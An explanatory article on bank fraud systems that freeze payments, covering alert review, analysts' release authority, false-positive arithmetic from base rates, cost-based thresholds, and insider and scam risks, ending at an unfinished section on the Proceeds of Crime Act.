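# Automatically frozen payments and the authority to release them

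## How a payment is frozen, reviewed and released

Banks and payment firms run software that estimates how likely each payment is to be fraudulent and can stop the money before it leaves. A freeze is any automatic restraint that stops money moving until someone or something lifts it. The software usually also sends an alert, which is a record of the suspicious payment or account, to an analyst, the employee or contractor who examines it. The analyst can let the money go only with release authority, which is permission, in the software and under the firm's rules, to lift a freeze. Some firms give analysts this authority, and others reserve it for someone more senior.

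Suppose a house buyer sends £180,000 to her solicitor two days before the purchase is due. She has never paid the solicitor before, and the sum is many times larger than anything else she has sent that year. The bank's software holds the payment. An analyst opens the alert, sees that she has banked there for eleven years and logged in from her usual phone, reads the note of a call in which she described the purchase, and concludes that the payment is genuine. The analyst's screen has buttons to recommend release and to escalate, but none to release the payment, so the money stays frozen until somebody else acts. *DRN-5598308*, from the Financial Ombudsman Service, the UK body that settles complaints against financial firms, concerns a real customer whose house-purchase money Santander withheld for further checks.

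There is some reason to flag a first, large payment to a new payee, because authorised push payment fraud also looks like this. In this type of fraud, a criminal deceives the victim into sending the money personally. If someone posed as the solicitor and emailed false bank details, the payment would look much the same in the bank's records. The money would go to a mule account, which receives or passes on stolen money with or without its holder's knowledge.

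### From risk score to alert

*Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) describes the usual sequence in retail banking. A machine-learning model gives the payment a risk score, which ranged from 1 to 99 in the paper's experiment on card transactions. A rule engine then applies the bank's business and fraud policies to the payment and its score. If the payment meets the conditions, the system generates an alert, which the customer or a fraud specialist has to resolve. Some newer designs use a language model for the scoring. In *SR-Fraud* (2026), the model uses the payment and the customer's established behaviour to assign a risk level from 1 to 5 before the payment settles. A fixed procedure then corrects borderline cases, using lessons that a separate agent draws offline from missed fraud and from estimates of wrongly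 blocked payments.

A score does nothing until the firm attaches an action to it. The threshold is the risk score above which the system acts, and many systems have more than one. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) gives the common form of the rule, with two thresholds θ₁ and θ₂ that each institution sets for itself:

- if the score is below θ₁, approve the payment;
- if the score is at least θ₁ but below θ₂, send the payment for review;
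- if the score is θ₂ or higher, decline it.

Under this rule, a person is involved only in the middle band. Firms also write rules based on the payment itself. Adyen's *Case management*, a guide for merchants who take payments through the company, gives the example of a rule that sends every transaction over €1,000 to manual review.

A payment can trigger an alert and still go through. Swift runs the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, and its *Payment Controls* lets a bank set each rule to a blocking or a non-blocking mode. In the non-blocking mode, the payment message goes out and the bank only receives an alert. Autobooks' *Using the Risk Management Dashboard*, for banks that use the company's bill-payment software, describes a similar choice, in which the default is to flag payments and let them continue.

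Any threshold produces mistakes. A false positive is a legitimate payment or customer that the system treats as fraudulent. The false-positive rate is the share of all legitimate payments that the system flags, while precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. The two are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely for the same system. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 payments, 200 of them fraudulent, and flags 150 of the frauds together with 998 legitimate payments. The false-positive rate is 998 out of 99,800, or 1%. Precision is 150 out of 1,148, or about 13%, so roughly seven in eight of the alerts an analyst reviews are for legitimate payments. Raising the threshold flags fewer legitimate payments but misses more fraud.

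### Examination and decision

Shen and Kurshan report that in up-to-date systems most alerts go to the customer through a mobile app or a message, and that specialists handle only those that are ineligible for this route or that the customer doesn't answer. The specialist searches internal and external records, compares the payment with past behaviour and may call the account holder.

The analyst then records a result. SAS's *Prescribed Environment for Payments* (2020) describes default settings for the software company's fraud product, which offer several possible results. "Verified activity" means that the customer has confirmed the payment. "Assumed genuine" means that the customer has not confirmed it, but the analyst has enough information to believe it is genuine. An analyst who cannot tell can save the case as pending, with or without a block, or reroute it to a queue for special handling.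 An analyst who reroutes the case cannot take any other action on the alert.

J.P. Morgan's *Alerts and Decisioning*, which covers payments by the bank's business clients, describes a sequence of payment order, screening, hold and notification. The payment is "pending" until it is either approved and released or rejected and cancelled. Somebody also has to set the default outcome for held payments that nobody decides on before the time limit. J.P. Morgan cancels them, while Adyen lets the merchant choose between collecting the money and cancelling.

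An override is a decision by a person that differs from the system's. A person can override the system by releasing a payment it froze or by blocking one it passed. Blocking a payment does not require release authority.

### Declines, payment holds and account freezes

When a firm declines a payment instead of freezing it, the customer keeps the money and the use of the account but has to try again, perhaps by another route. There is no held payment to release, and often nobody reviews the case. Under Adyen's rules, for example, a transaction that the risk system blocks never enters the review queue. An analyst who later finds that the decline was a mistake can at most make sure the next attempt succeeds.

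A payment hold pauses a single payment while the rest of the account keeps working. The firm can still send the money as the customer asked during the hold, but not after rejecting the payment. Adyen's reviewers can later mark a closed case "Genuine", but if the rejection cancelled the payment, the cancellation is permanent and the new label only informs later decisions.

Releasing the payment does not undo any losses the delay caused either. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) covers outgoing payments that a firm delays on reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The firm must cover interest and charges that the customer directly incurs from the delay, such as a third party's late payment fee, but need not cover wider losses, such as those from an investment the customer could not make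 in time. A delay can also cause a house purchase to fail, and in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4919193* a buyer lost a deposit that a quicker account review would have saved.

An account freeze is much more restrictive than a hold on one payment, because the customer cannot use any money in the account. If the bank holds only the house buyer's transfer, she can still buy food and pay the removal firm with the rest of her balance. One suspicious payment can lead to either restraint. SAS supplies separate codes for stopping a transaction and for blocking an account, a customer, a device, or online or telephone access. It also has separate codes for releasing a transaction and for unblocking an account or customer, so a firm may lift one restraint and leave the other in place. The harm is greater when the customer does not know about the restraint. The Financial Ombudsman Service's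 *Frozen accounts and blocked payments* notes complaints from people who say they could have made other arrangements if their bank had told them.

### Restraints that come from outside the firm

Courts, police and sanctions authorities can also cause a bank to freeze money, which may look the same to the customer as a fraud freeze. A fraud freeze rests on the bank's own suspicion, so the bank can lift it when that suspicion goes away. If a court order or sanctions law requires the freeze, the bank has a legal duty to keep it in place, even if an analyst believes the customer is honest.

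The boundary is less clear at the start of a case. A sanctions filter compares names in a payment with names on a list, and many matches concern a different person with a similar name. Bank staff can clear these matches themselves, since the legal prohibition applies only to true matches. Suspicion of fraud can also overlap with suspicion of money laundering. The FCA tells firms to assess whether they may delay a payment separately from whether they must file a report under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 or the Terrorism Act 2000. Delaying a payment does not give the firm further grounds to refuse it. The FCA adds that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious and is only a basis for initial inquiry.

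### The people who handle an alert

The house buyer will probably speak first to a call-centre agent, who can take her explanation and pass it on but often has no say over the payment. According to the table of roles in *Reviewing Payments*, from the small payments vendor BoomFi, customer-service and finance staff cannot decide on held payments, while payment operations, compliance operations and administrators can.

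The first-line analyst reads the alert, and the job can be mostly sorting. In a fictional example in IBM's *Getting started*, a guide to counter-fraud software, a customer transfers $25,000, the system raises an alert, and a member of the triage team reviews it and routes it for further investigation. At the payment processor Payrix, the analyst who reviews a high-value transaction asks for documents if necessary, and an unresolved case is escalated after one business day.

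A senior reviewer, usually called a supervisor in software manuals, assigns work to the analyst, takes escalated cases, and confirms or reverses the analyst's recommendations. The compliance officer is responsible for the firm's duties under money-laundering and sanctions law. An outside agency, such as the police, becomes involved if the firm reports the case or if the agency asked for the restraint. For business accounts, the customer's own staff may also take part. According to J.P. Morgan's *Core concepts*, the customer's authorised users can approve or reject many held payments, but the bank decides on those that trigger certain bank-level fraud rules.

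### Viewing, recommending and releasing

The permissions to view an alert, recommend an outcome and release the money are separate, so a firm can give them to different people. Oracle's *Alerts Decision*, which documents a sanctions-type payment filter, includes all three. A Reviewer cannot access the decision. In the standard workflow, an Analyst can block, release or escalate. The firm can instead switch on a "four-eyes" workflow, a form of two-person approval in which one employee proposes a release and another must confirm it. The Analyst's options then become "Recommend to Block", "Recommend to Release" and "Escalate", and the Supervisor can release the payment, block it or send the alert back for more analysis.

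When the Analyst recommends release, the alert's status changes to "Release Recommended", and Oracle already calls the alert a "False Positive". The payment still has to wait for the Supervisor, so the house buyer's money can remain frozen after the Analyst has identified the mistake.

Fraud software can also let analysts release payments themselves. Oracle's *OFS Fraud Enterprise Edition (Real Time Fraud) Administration and Configuration Guide* lists default roles for a different product: an Auditor only views alerts, an Analyst takes action on transactions, and a Senior Supervisor can also decide alerts in bulk. The accompanying user guide (Oracle, 2023) describes its readers as analysts who make quick decisions to hold or release. Under those defaults, the analyst in the house-purchase case could have released the payment. Swift lets each bank choose whether one person or two must approve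 a release. These manuals show what the software permits, but not how many banks choose each setting. Some firms withhold release authority partly because an employee might collude with a fraudster.

### What a review needs in order to correct a mistake

A review corrects an error only if the reviewer has the information, the time and the authority to change the outcome. If any of these is missing, the error can remain even though a person has looked at the payment.

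The alert page in Oracle's fraud product shows the score and what triggered it, the customer's occupation, income, latest login and last password change, the state of the account, and a history of earlier actions on the alert. But it may not show whether the account number really belongs to the house buyer's solicitor, which would settle her case, and the analyst may have to telephone someone to find out. This takes time, and the alert list includes a service deadline in minutes. Shen and Kurshan describe teams that run out of capacity and drop alerts or push them into a backlog.

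The analyst in the house-purchase case had enough information and time, and lacked only the authority to release the payment. A release button would have corrected that error. It would help much less if an analyst could not reach the customer or check the payee, because the analyst would be guessing, and releasing the payment by mistake could send the buyer's £180,000 to a criminal.

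## Why many frozen payments are legitimate

Because fraud is rare, a system that wrongly flags only a tiny share of legitimate payments can still freeze far more legitimate payments than fraudulent ones. The ratio depends largely on the base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent.

### The base rate

Brazil's central bank, for example, publishes the number of payments that customers contest as fraud on Pix, the instant-payment network it operates. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator of fraud on the network, uses these data for 2025. Customers contested 0.030% of payments that year, and institutions accepted the claim for 0.0056% of all payments, or roughly one in 18,000.

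At the accepted rate, 560 of every 10 million payments are fraudulent and 9,999,440 are legitimate. Suppose that a bank's system catches 90% of the frauds and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Both of these rates are illustrative. The system then stops:

- 560 × 0.9 = 504 frauds;
- 9,999,440 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 legitimate payments.

Precision is 504 out of about 10,500, or just under 5%, so about 19 in 20 of the stopped payments are genuine. Better detection of fraud would hardly change this. If the system caught all 560 frauds, precision would rise only to 5.3%. To get precision up to 50%, the bank would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.005%, which is one legitimate payment in 20,000. In general, if π is the base rate, r the share of frauds caught and f the false-positive rate, then

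precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is also very small. Pix carried 5.94 billion payments a month in 2025, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% across the network would mean almost 6 million wrongly stopped payments a month.

Accepted claims understate fraud because they leave out victims who never complain or whose claims fail. The payment firm PagBrasil cites a 2024 report in which only 5% of Pix scam victims knew how to use the claims mechanism and 68% had never heard of it. Banking apps have had a button for contesting a payment only since October 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025). PagBrasil also gives two higher estimates of the fraud rate, 7 per 100,000 payments from the central bank and 12 per 100,000 from Abecs, an association of the Brazilian card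 industry, which competes with Pix. The table repeats the calculation with each figure and the same two illustrative rates.

| Measure of fraud | Frauds in 10 million payments | Frauds stopped | Legitimate payments stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims, 2025 | 560 | 504 | about 10,000 | 4.8% |
| Central bank, 7 per 100,000 | 700 | 630 | about 10,000 | 5.9% |
| Abecs, 12 per 100,000 | 1,200 | 1,080 | about 10,000 | 9.7% |
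| All contested payments, 2025 | 3,000 | 2,700 | about 10,000 | 21% |

The last row counts every contested payment as fraud, even where the institution rejected the claim, and nearly four in five stopped payments are still legitimate. Half of the stopped payments would be fraudulent only if true fraud were about 20 times as common as accepted claims.

### Published error rates

Publicly available measurements cover very different sets of payments. Most concern declines and card payments, and none gives a rate for held bank transfers.

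*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) has the most recent figures. On the test data, its model caught 1,141 frauds, missed 2,923, and flagged 190 of about 114,000 legitimate payments. That is a false-positive rate of 0.167% and a precision of 85.7%. These figures are consistent with the Pix arithmetic because 3.4% of the test payments were fraudulent, about 600 times the rate of accepted claims on Pix. At the same catch rate and false-positive rate, the model would stop about 157 frauds and 16,700 legitimate payments out of 10 million Pix payments, for a precision below 1%. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to a bank that does not know the share of fraud in the vendor's data.

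Stripe, which processes online payments for businesses, is one of the few firms to publish an error rate for its live fraud system. *How we built it*, an article by a Stripe engineer from around 2023, reports that the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent. A million payments would then include about 1,000 frauds and 999 wrongly blocked legitimate payments. If the system caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would be mistakes, and the share would be higher if it missed some. This assumes that the 1 in 1,000 figure includes the fraud attempts that Stripe blocks.

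*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) used the risk scores from the system that the Spanish bank BBVA then ran on card payments. With the threshold set to catch at least 89% of frauds, 11.7% of the transactions the system flagged were fraudulent, and it flagged 289,124 legitimate transactions in a test set of 1.85 million. Every card in the test set had been used fraudulently at least once. Fraud was far rarer across the bank's 900 million transactions, at about 1 in 7,400, so the fraudulent share of flagged transactions was probably even lower for the full customer base. The study's own model raised that share to 41% in the test set at the same catch rate, largely by comparing each transaction with the card's history.

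None of these measurements is as high as the often-repeated figure of over 90% false alerts, though BBVA's old system comes close at 88%. Wedge and colleagues also quote a 2015 estimate by the research firm Javelin that one in five transactions declared fraudulent was actually fraud, which makes 80% false. No single percentage could be right for every firm, because the share of false alerts depends on how common fraud is. With the illustrative rates used for Pix, more than 90% of alerts are false once fraud is rarer than about one payment in 8,100. Fraud on Pix is well below that rate if measured by accepted claims, but fraud on Stripe is not.

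### When it pays to freeze a payment that is probably genuine

A firm can know that most of the payments it stops are genuine and still have good reason to stop them, because a missed fraud usually costs much more than an unnecessary freeze. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, H the cost of stopping a legitimate payment, and L the loss avoided by stopping a fraud. If the firm freezes the payment, the expected cost is (1 − p)H, since the freeze does harm only when the payment is legitimate. If the firm lets the payment go, the expected cost is pL. Freezing is cheaper when

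pL > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + L).

With L = 1,000 and H = 50, the threshold is 50/1,050, or 4.8%. A payment with a 6% probability of fraud is 94% likely to be genuine, but the firm should still freeze it, because letting it through costs 60 on average and freezing it costs 47. The rule requires an actual probability, so a firm whose software gives scores from 1 to 99 first has to work out how often payments at each score turn out to be fraud.

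Many firms choose a false-positive rate they can tolerate instead of writing down H and L. The formula can then be worked backwards to find the relative weights their choice implies. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) does this for synthetic bank account applications, following a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Charles Elkan. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold was 0.051 and the model caught 57.9% of the frauds. That threshold means that wrongly rejecting an applicant counts for about one nineteenth as much as missing a fraud. The overall rate of 5% also hid a difference between age groups. Models trained on these data tend to raise more false alerts for applicants aged 50 or over, and when the model decided alone, one age group's false-positive rate was three times the other's.

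The threshold also depends on the amount of the payment. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) derives a threshold for bank transfers equal to a fixed cost divided by the amount. This is the same formula if every flagged transfer costs the bank a fixed sum c to deal with, so that H = c and L is the amount minus c. In the paper's example, it can be rational to block a €1,000 transfer with a 10% probability of fraud, even though the transfer is most likely legitimate.

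The rule freezes large transfers on much weaker suspicion. Suppose that dealing with a flagged payment costs the bank £20. For the house buyer's £180,000, the threshold is 20/180,000, or about 1 in 9,000, and almost any doubt about the payee exceeds it. The formula leaves out the harm to the buyer if her purchase falls through. If the harm of a wrongful freeze also grows with the amount, as it plainly does for her, a fixed cost makes H too small for large payments.

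An online retailer loses more profit by turning away an honest buyer when the order is larger. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in production at Amazon that decides whether to pass an order or send it to an investigator. Its threshold for investigating an order also reduces to H/(H + L), with H = vm + c + f and L = vd − c, where v is the order's value, m is the profit margin, d is the share of the value lost to a missed fraud, c is the cost of an investigation and f is a "friction" cost for annoying an honest customer. For a $500 pair of shoes with a 10% margin, a 90% loss on fraud, a $5 investigation and $20 of friction (all illustrative values), H is 75, L is 445 and the threshold is 14%. With the same margin and loss rate, the threshold falls as orders get more expensive, but it never goes below 10% because the lost profit grows too. A bank doesn't earn 10%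 on a transfer, so its threshold can fall almost to zero.

### Who bears the cost of a wrongful freeze

In the first example, H was 50, which was the cost to everyone. If the firm bears only 5 of that and the customer bears the other 45, the firm's own threshold is 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. At the margin, the firm would stop 200 legitimate payments to prevent one fraud, instead of the 20 it would stop if it bore the whole cost. It would therefore freeze a payment with a 1% probability of fraud, because on average the freeze costs the firm about 5 and saves it 10. Including the customer's share, the freeze costs almost 50 to save 10.

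Friction in Butler and colleagues' formula has the same limitation. They define it as the customer's reduced lifetime value to the company, or the price of a coupon, so a delay that does the customer serious harm but doesn't change what she later spends at Amazon adds nothing to H.

Duties to reimburse victims raise L, the bank's loss per fraud case, and so lower its threshold. Without a duty to refund authorised push payment fraud, the bank might lose only, say, 50 per case in complaint handling and lost business, which with H = 5 gives a threshold of 9%. If the bank has to refund the full 1,000, the threshold drops to 0.5%. In Brazil, Nunes reported that the São Paulo state court gave its judges guidance in 2022 that strengthened victims' claims to refunds from banks after atypical account activity. Little of the money comes back from the criminals. According to Zeimarani and colleagues,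 the central bank's claims mechanism returned about 9% of the value of accepted claims in 2025.

There is a good case for reimbursement because it protects victims and puts the loss from missed fraud on the bank, which can see suspicious patterns that a customer can't. But it changes only L. The FCA guidance described earlier does not make UK firms cover the customer's wider losses from a delay, so most of H can stay with the customer. When L rises and H stays the same, the threshold falls and the bank freezes more legitimate payments.

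In the BBVA study, Wedge and colleagues assume that the bank refunds missed fraud in full. They also assume that half of the customers whose purchases are wrongly declined succeed on a second try, and that the bank loses its 1.75% fee on the rest. For a €100 purchase, a missed fraud therefore costs the bank €100, and a wrong decline costs it about 88 cents on average. Much of the remaining cost of a wrong decline falls on the shop. In the Javelin report, 26% of shoppers whose cards were declined bought less from that merchant afterwards and 32% stopped buying there.

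Wedge and colleagues then set the threshold of the same model in two ways. When they tuned it for precision, it flagged 53,592 legitimate transactions, and they estimated that its errors would cost the bank €678,000 in total. When they weighted each transaction by its amount, to catch the expensive frauds, the estimated cost fell by about €423,000 to €255,000, but the number of wrongly flagged transactions rose by nearly 80,000 to 133,254.

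Researchers disagree widely about how to weigh false declines against missed frauds. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* counts one false decline as 13 missed frauds because a wrongly rejected customer may take years of future business elsewhere. This gives a threshold of 13/14, or 92.9%. *SecureBank* (2025) counts one missed fraud as 50 false alarms, which gives a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%, but states that the ratio is an experimental assumption, not an estimate of banks' real costs. The 13 to 1 ratio would rule out another setting in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, which achieved 85.7% precision, because its 190 false positives would weigh more than twice as much as the 1,141 frauds it caught. The paper treats the 13 to 1 setting and the 85.7% precision setting as separate ways of running the same model.

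Part of the disagreement may be about whose losses count. A false decline is expensive for a shop because the shopper can easily buy from someone else the next day, whereas changing banks takes more effort. The harm to the customer also seems to be the least well measured quantity in this literature. In their simulator, Zeimarani and colleagues set it at R$50 plus 2% of the payment, which they record as an assumption.

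### Why firms often do not know their error rate

To set a threshold well, a firm also needs to know how often it freezes legitimate payments, and ordinary records don't contain this. When a firm lets a fraudulent payment through, the victim often complains, so the firm learns of its mistake. But if the firm blocks the payment, the money never reaches the payee, and nothing that happens afterwards reveals whether the payee was a criminal.

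A customer's reaction to a freeze is weak evidence of whether the payment was legitimate. Some honest customers complain, but others give up or pay another way, and in the bank's records they can look like criminals who gave up. A customer's confirmation isn't conclusive either, because someone deceived by a criminal will also say that the payment is genuine. If the bank counts only upheld complaints as false positives, it will report far fewer than it has.

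In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about his work at Stripe, Manapat describes the practical problem this causes. Say the firm blocks every payment with a score above 50, and a business complains that the system is rejecting its good customers, so somebody suggests raising the threshold to 70. The firm can't predict the effect, because it has blocked every payment with a score between 50 and 70 and never seen how they would have turned out.

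The missing outcomes also make the data worse for training the next model. In Manapat's account, a model retrained a year later with the same method and the same amount of data performed much worse, first in validation and then in production. He attributes the size of the drop to the earlier model rather than to fraudsters adapting. The earlier model had blocked the frauds it recognised, so they no longer appeared in the data as disputed payments, and the new model had few examples of them to learn from. Treating every blocked payment as fraud would not fix this, because the new model would learn to repeat the old one's mistakes.

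### Releasing a random sample

A firm can estimate what would have happened to the payments it stops by releasing a small random fraction of them. If it releases a fraction q, each released payment represents 1/q payments, so the firm multiplies each result by 1/q to estimate the total. The choice has to be random because if analysts picked payments that looked safe, the sample would make the system seem worse than it is.

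Suppose a system stops 10,000 payments and the bank releases 2% of them, so each of the 200 released payments represents 50. After enough time for victims to complain, 190 prove genuine and 10 fraudulent. The bank estimates that 190 × 50 = 9,500 of the 10,000 payments, or 95%, were wrongly stopped. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200), or about 3 percentage points either way. The bank let 10 frauds through to get this estimate. Halving the margin would take four times as many releases and let through about 40 frauds.

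With the earlier values of L = 1,000 and H = 50, the 10 frauds cost 10,000 and the 190 customers spared a wrongful freeze gained 9,500, so the experiment's benefits almost cover its losses. A firm that bears only 5 of the 50 that each wrongful freeze costs saves 950, which leaves it with a net cost of about 9,000. Unless it also values what it learns, it has little reason to find out how often its freezes are wrong.

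Stripe has tested its fraud detection by letting through a random sample of real payments that it would otherwise have blocked. Manapat explains the method with invented figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, and the firm lets a random 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraud, so the firm estimates that 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraud, a precision of 80%. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through, so the system catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

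Releasing the same fraction of payments at every score wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat suggests releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the firm is least sure, and very few at the top of the scale, perhaps 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The firm then weights each released payment by 1 divided by its chance of release, so a payment released with probability 0.2 counts as five. A risk team can limit the cost by setting a monthly budget for the fraud it is willing to let through, such as the $10,000 in Manapat's example.

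The firm can also use the same weighted records to answer the question about raising the threshold, since they include some outcomes from every score range. It can compare any number of thresholds or new models without trying each one on customers. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, Senthil Nathan also recommends this kind of evaluation because the system changes the outcomes its developers must use to judge it.

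The estimates can be unstable, and Stripe saw precision and the share of frauds caught jump sharply when it tracked them over a rolling 90-day window. If the firm releases 1 in 10,000 of the payments with a score of 100, each released payment has a weight of 10,000, and both measures move whenever one enters or leaves the window. The calculation also assumes that the released payments are independent of each other. A criminal may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends releasing or blocking the whole session.

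Random release is harder to justify for large bank transfers. A wrongly released card payment is often a modest sum that the cardholder can dispute, but a transfer to a mule account may be someone's savings and often can't be recovered. No bank would release the house buyer's £180,000 at random. A bank could limit the experiment to small payments and promise to refund any victim in full, but the experiment would provide no evidence about large ones.

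For large payments, the bank could thoroughly investigate a random sample of freezes by calling each customer on a known number and checking who owns the receiving account. This takes staff time but doesn't risk fraud losses. The estimate depends on the investigations being accurate, and a deceived customer who insists that the payment is genuine could still mislead the investigator.

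## Why the analyst often cannot release the payment

An analyst who has established that a payment is genuine may still be unable to release it. Sometimes the firm withholds that authority to guard against bribery, deception or accidents. In other cases the law or a contract gives the decision to another organisation, and the firm's managers can't change that by adjusting a setting.

### Permissions in the software

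Fraud software gives each user a role that determines which buttons they can use. Microsoft's *Payment service provider user roles and access* lists the roles in a product for companies that process payments for merchants. Microsoft stopped selling the product in February 2025, but few vendors publish such a complete list. The table shows the access five of the roles have.

| Role | Transaction details | Notes | Case under review | Decision rules |
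|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer Service Support | read | write | none | none |
| Fraud Analyst | read | read | read | read |
| Manual Review Agent | read | write | write | none |
| Fraud Supervisor | read | write | write | read |
| Fraud Manager | read | write | write | write |

Write access lets a Manual Review Agent approve a case, reject it or send it back to the queue. The Fraud Analyst can read the whole case but can't decide it or add a note explaining why the system is wrong. The customer-service agent can write down the customer's explanation but can't open the case. The Manual Review Agent can release the payment but can't see the rule that stopped it, so they may have to correct the same mistake many times.

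Adyen's *User roles* similarly lists separate roles for viewing and deciding. One role lets a user see the detailed risk results for each transaction, and another lets a user act on payments in the review queue. One role lets a user view payouts to bank accounts, and another lets a user confirm or decline them.

These limits protect against accidents as well as dishonesty. A reviewer in Adyen's queue can tick several payments and accept them all at once, so a careless click could let through a batch of fraudulent orders. The limits also add a handover whenever the person who spots a mistake has the wrong role. Changing roles is technically easy. In Microsoft's system, a Fraud Supervisor can give a colleague the Manual Review Agent role, and an Adyen user who manages other users can assign any role they hold themselves. If an analyst has no release button, a manager has usually chosen not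 to grant it.

### Bribed and deceived employees

In June 2026, a US court sentenced a former TD Bank employee to two years in prison for taking bribes and helping to launder drug money. According to the US Department of Justice's *TD Bank Insider Sentenced to Prison for Accepting Bribes*, he unblocked debit cards that the bank had restricted because of suspicious activity. The bank was right to restrict the cards, but one person with the power to lift the restrictions made them useless. His accomplices moved about $5.5 million out of the country, and he received a little over $6,000. Bribing someone to release funds can therefore cost a criminal far less than the release is worth.

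He worked in retail banking, not fraud review, and he also opened the accounts, so the case doesn't show how much of the money depended on the unblocking. But it does show why a bank would want few people to have this power. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 1 employee in 2,000 would accept a bribe in any year. If 200 analysts can release large transfers, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them is corrupt. If only 10 supervisors can, the chance is 0.5%. A convincing caller posing as the customer might also trick an honest employee into releasing a payment, but only if that employee has the power to release it.

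Restricting who can release payments does not prevent other kinds of insider fraud, because analysts still need to see customer information to do their work. The US Department of Justice's *Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Fraud Schemes at Two Financial Institutions* describes an employee who looked for accounts with large balances and passed on confidential customer information. He received at least $155,000 in bribes, and the schemes he took part in caused about $3.4 million in fraud losses. *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced to Prison*, a notice from the inspector general of the US deposit insurer (FDIC OIG), describes another employee who supplied customer information and also processed some of the criminals' transactions. That scheme led to about $485,000 of fraud at the bank.

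The restriction also moves work to the supervisors. If 10 supervisors have to confirm what 200 analysts have decided, customers have to wait for those 10. A corrupt supervisor can also do more damage than a corrupt analyst.

### Customers who have been coached

In authorised push payment fraud, the customer unknowingly helps the criminal, who may have warned them that the bank will ask questions and told them what to say. When the analyst calls, the customer sincerely asks the bank to release the money and may be angry about the delay.

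Procedures designed for stolen passwords and cards work badly when a scam victim has authorised the payment. When a customer confirms a payment, the result is "Verified activity", which SAS classes as "confirmed no risk". The default settings include a ready-made memo that records the customer's confirmation that the activity is genuine and ends with "No further action". An analyst may choose "Confirmed fraud" only when the customer has confirmed that the activity was unauthorised. SAS lists scams among the possible fraud types for this result, but a victim who still believes the criminal will confirm that the payment was authorised.

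A calculation with invented figures shows how much the type of fraud matters. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent, and calls every customer. Of the 900 customers with genuine payments, 882 confirm them.

- If the frauds come from stolen passwords, the real account holders disown almost all of them, and perhaps 2 confirm by mistake. Of the 884 confirmed payments, 0.2% are fraudulent.
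- If the frauds are authorised push payments, perhaps 90 of the 100 victims confirm. Of the 972 confirmed payments, 9.3% are fraudulent, which is hardly less than the 10% before the calls.

With the earlier values of L = 1,000 and H = 50, freezing a payment is cheaper than releasing it when the probability of fraud is above 4.8%. The bank should therefore release the confirmed payments in the first case and keep holding them in the second.

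Better evidence must come from a source the criminal doesn't control. For the house buyer, the analyst could look up the solicitor's number in a professional register and call to ask whether the account details are right. If 95% of the genuine payments and 5% of the frauds pass such a check, only about 0.5% of the confirmed payments that pass are fraudulent, so the bank can release them.

Coached victims are a good reason to refuse a release that rests only on the customer's word, but a much weaker reason to take release authority away from the analyst. A supervisor who reads a note of the same phone call has the same poor evidence, so escalation adds a delay without making the decision more accurate. The supervisor may be better at resisting pressure, since an upset customer is not on the line. This caution also holds up honest customers' payments, because an honest buyer gives the same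 answers as a well-coached victim and cannot prove over the phone that she hasn't been coached.

### Analysts who may release but decline

Some analysts have the authority to release a payment but don't use it. Under SAS's default settings, an analyst with reasonable doubts about a payment can save the case with a block instead of releasing the money. An analyst without release authority doesn't have that choice, but the customer sees a frozen payment in both cases.

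An analyst is more likely to be blamed for releasing a fraudulent payment than for leaving a genuine one frozen, and so has a reason to keep the block. If a released payment turns out to be fraudulent, the victim complains, and the firm can find out who released it. Adyen's software, for example, keeps an audit trail of the changes users make to what an account holder may do. A genuine payment left frozen is seldom discovered, so there is usually no known mistake to trace to anyone.

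The formula for the firm's threshold can also be applied to an analyst's private interests. Suppose releasing a fraudulent payment does the analyst 100 units of harm at work. A wrongful freeze does 5 units if somebody traces it, which happens one time in 20, so the expected harm is 0.25. The analyst's own threshold is 0.25/100.25, or about 0.25%. An analyst who considered only these harms would keep holding a payment that was 99.7% likely to be genuine, even though it should be released under the firm's threshold of 4.8%. This is an inference from incentives, using invented values, and doesn't measure how analysts behave.

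The rules on suspected criminal money give firms a similar incentive. The UK's National Crime Agency, which receives reports of suspected money laundering, tells firms in *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025) to make sure staff can't override account restrictions without proper oversight. If money moves during a legally required freeze, the agency expects the firm to report the breach to it and to the firm's regulator. The agency also makes its own referral, and those responsible may face prosecution. The agency offers an urgent review for customers in hardship, which may end the freeze sooner but doesn't hold anyone responsible for causing it.

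Tracing releases to named people does deter bribery and carelessness, but it also leaves some customers' payments frozen because nobody wants to sign for them. Giving analysts more permissions won't fix that reluctance, and blaming them more fairly won't help those who have no release button. A firm can often tell which problem it has from its own records. If analysts keep recommending releases that supervisors later approve, they lack authority. If they have authority and keep blocking payments anyway, the firm should look at how it treats their mistakes.

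### Consent under the Proceeds of Crime Act

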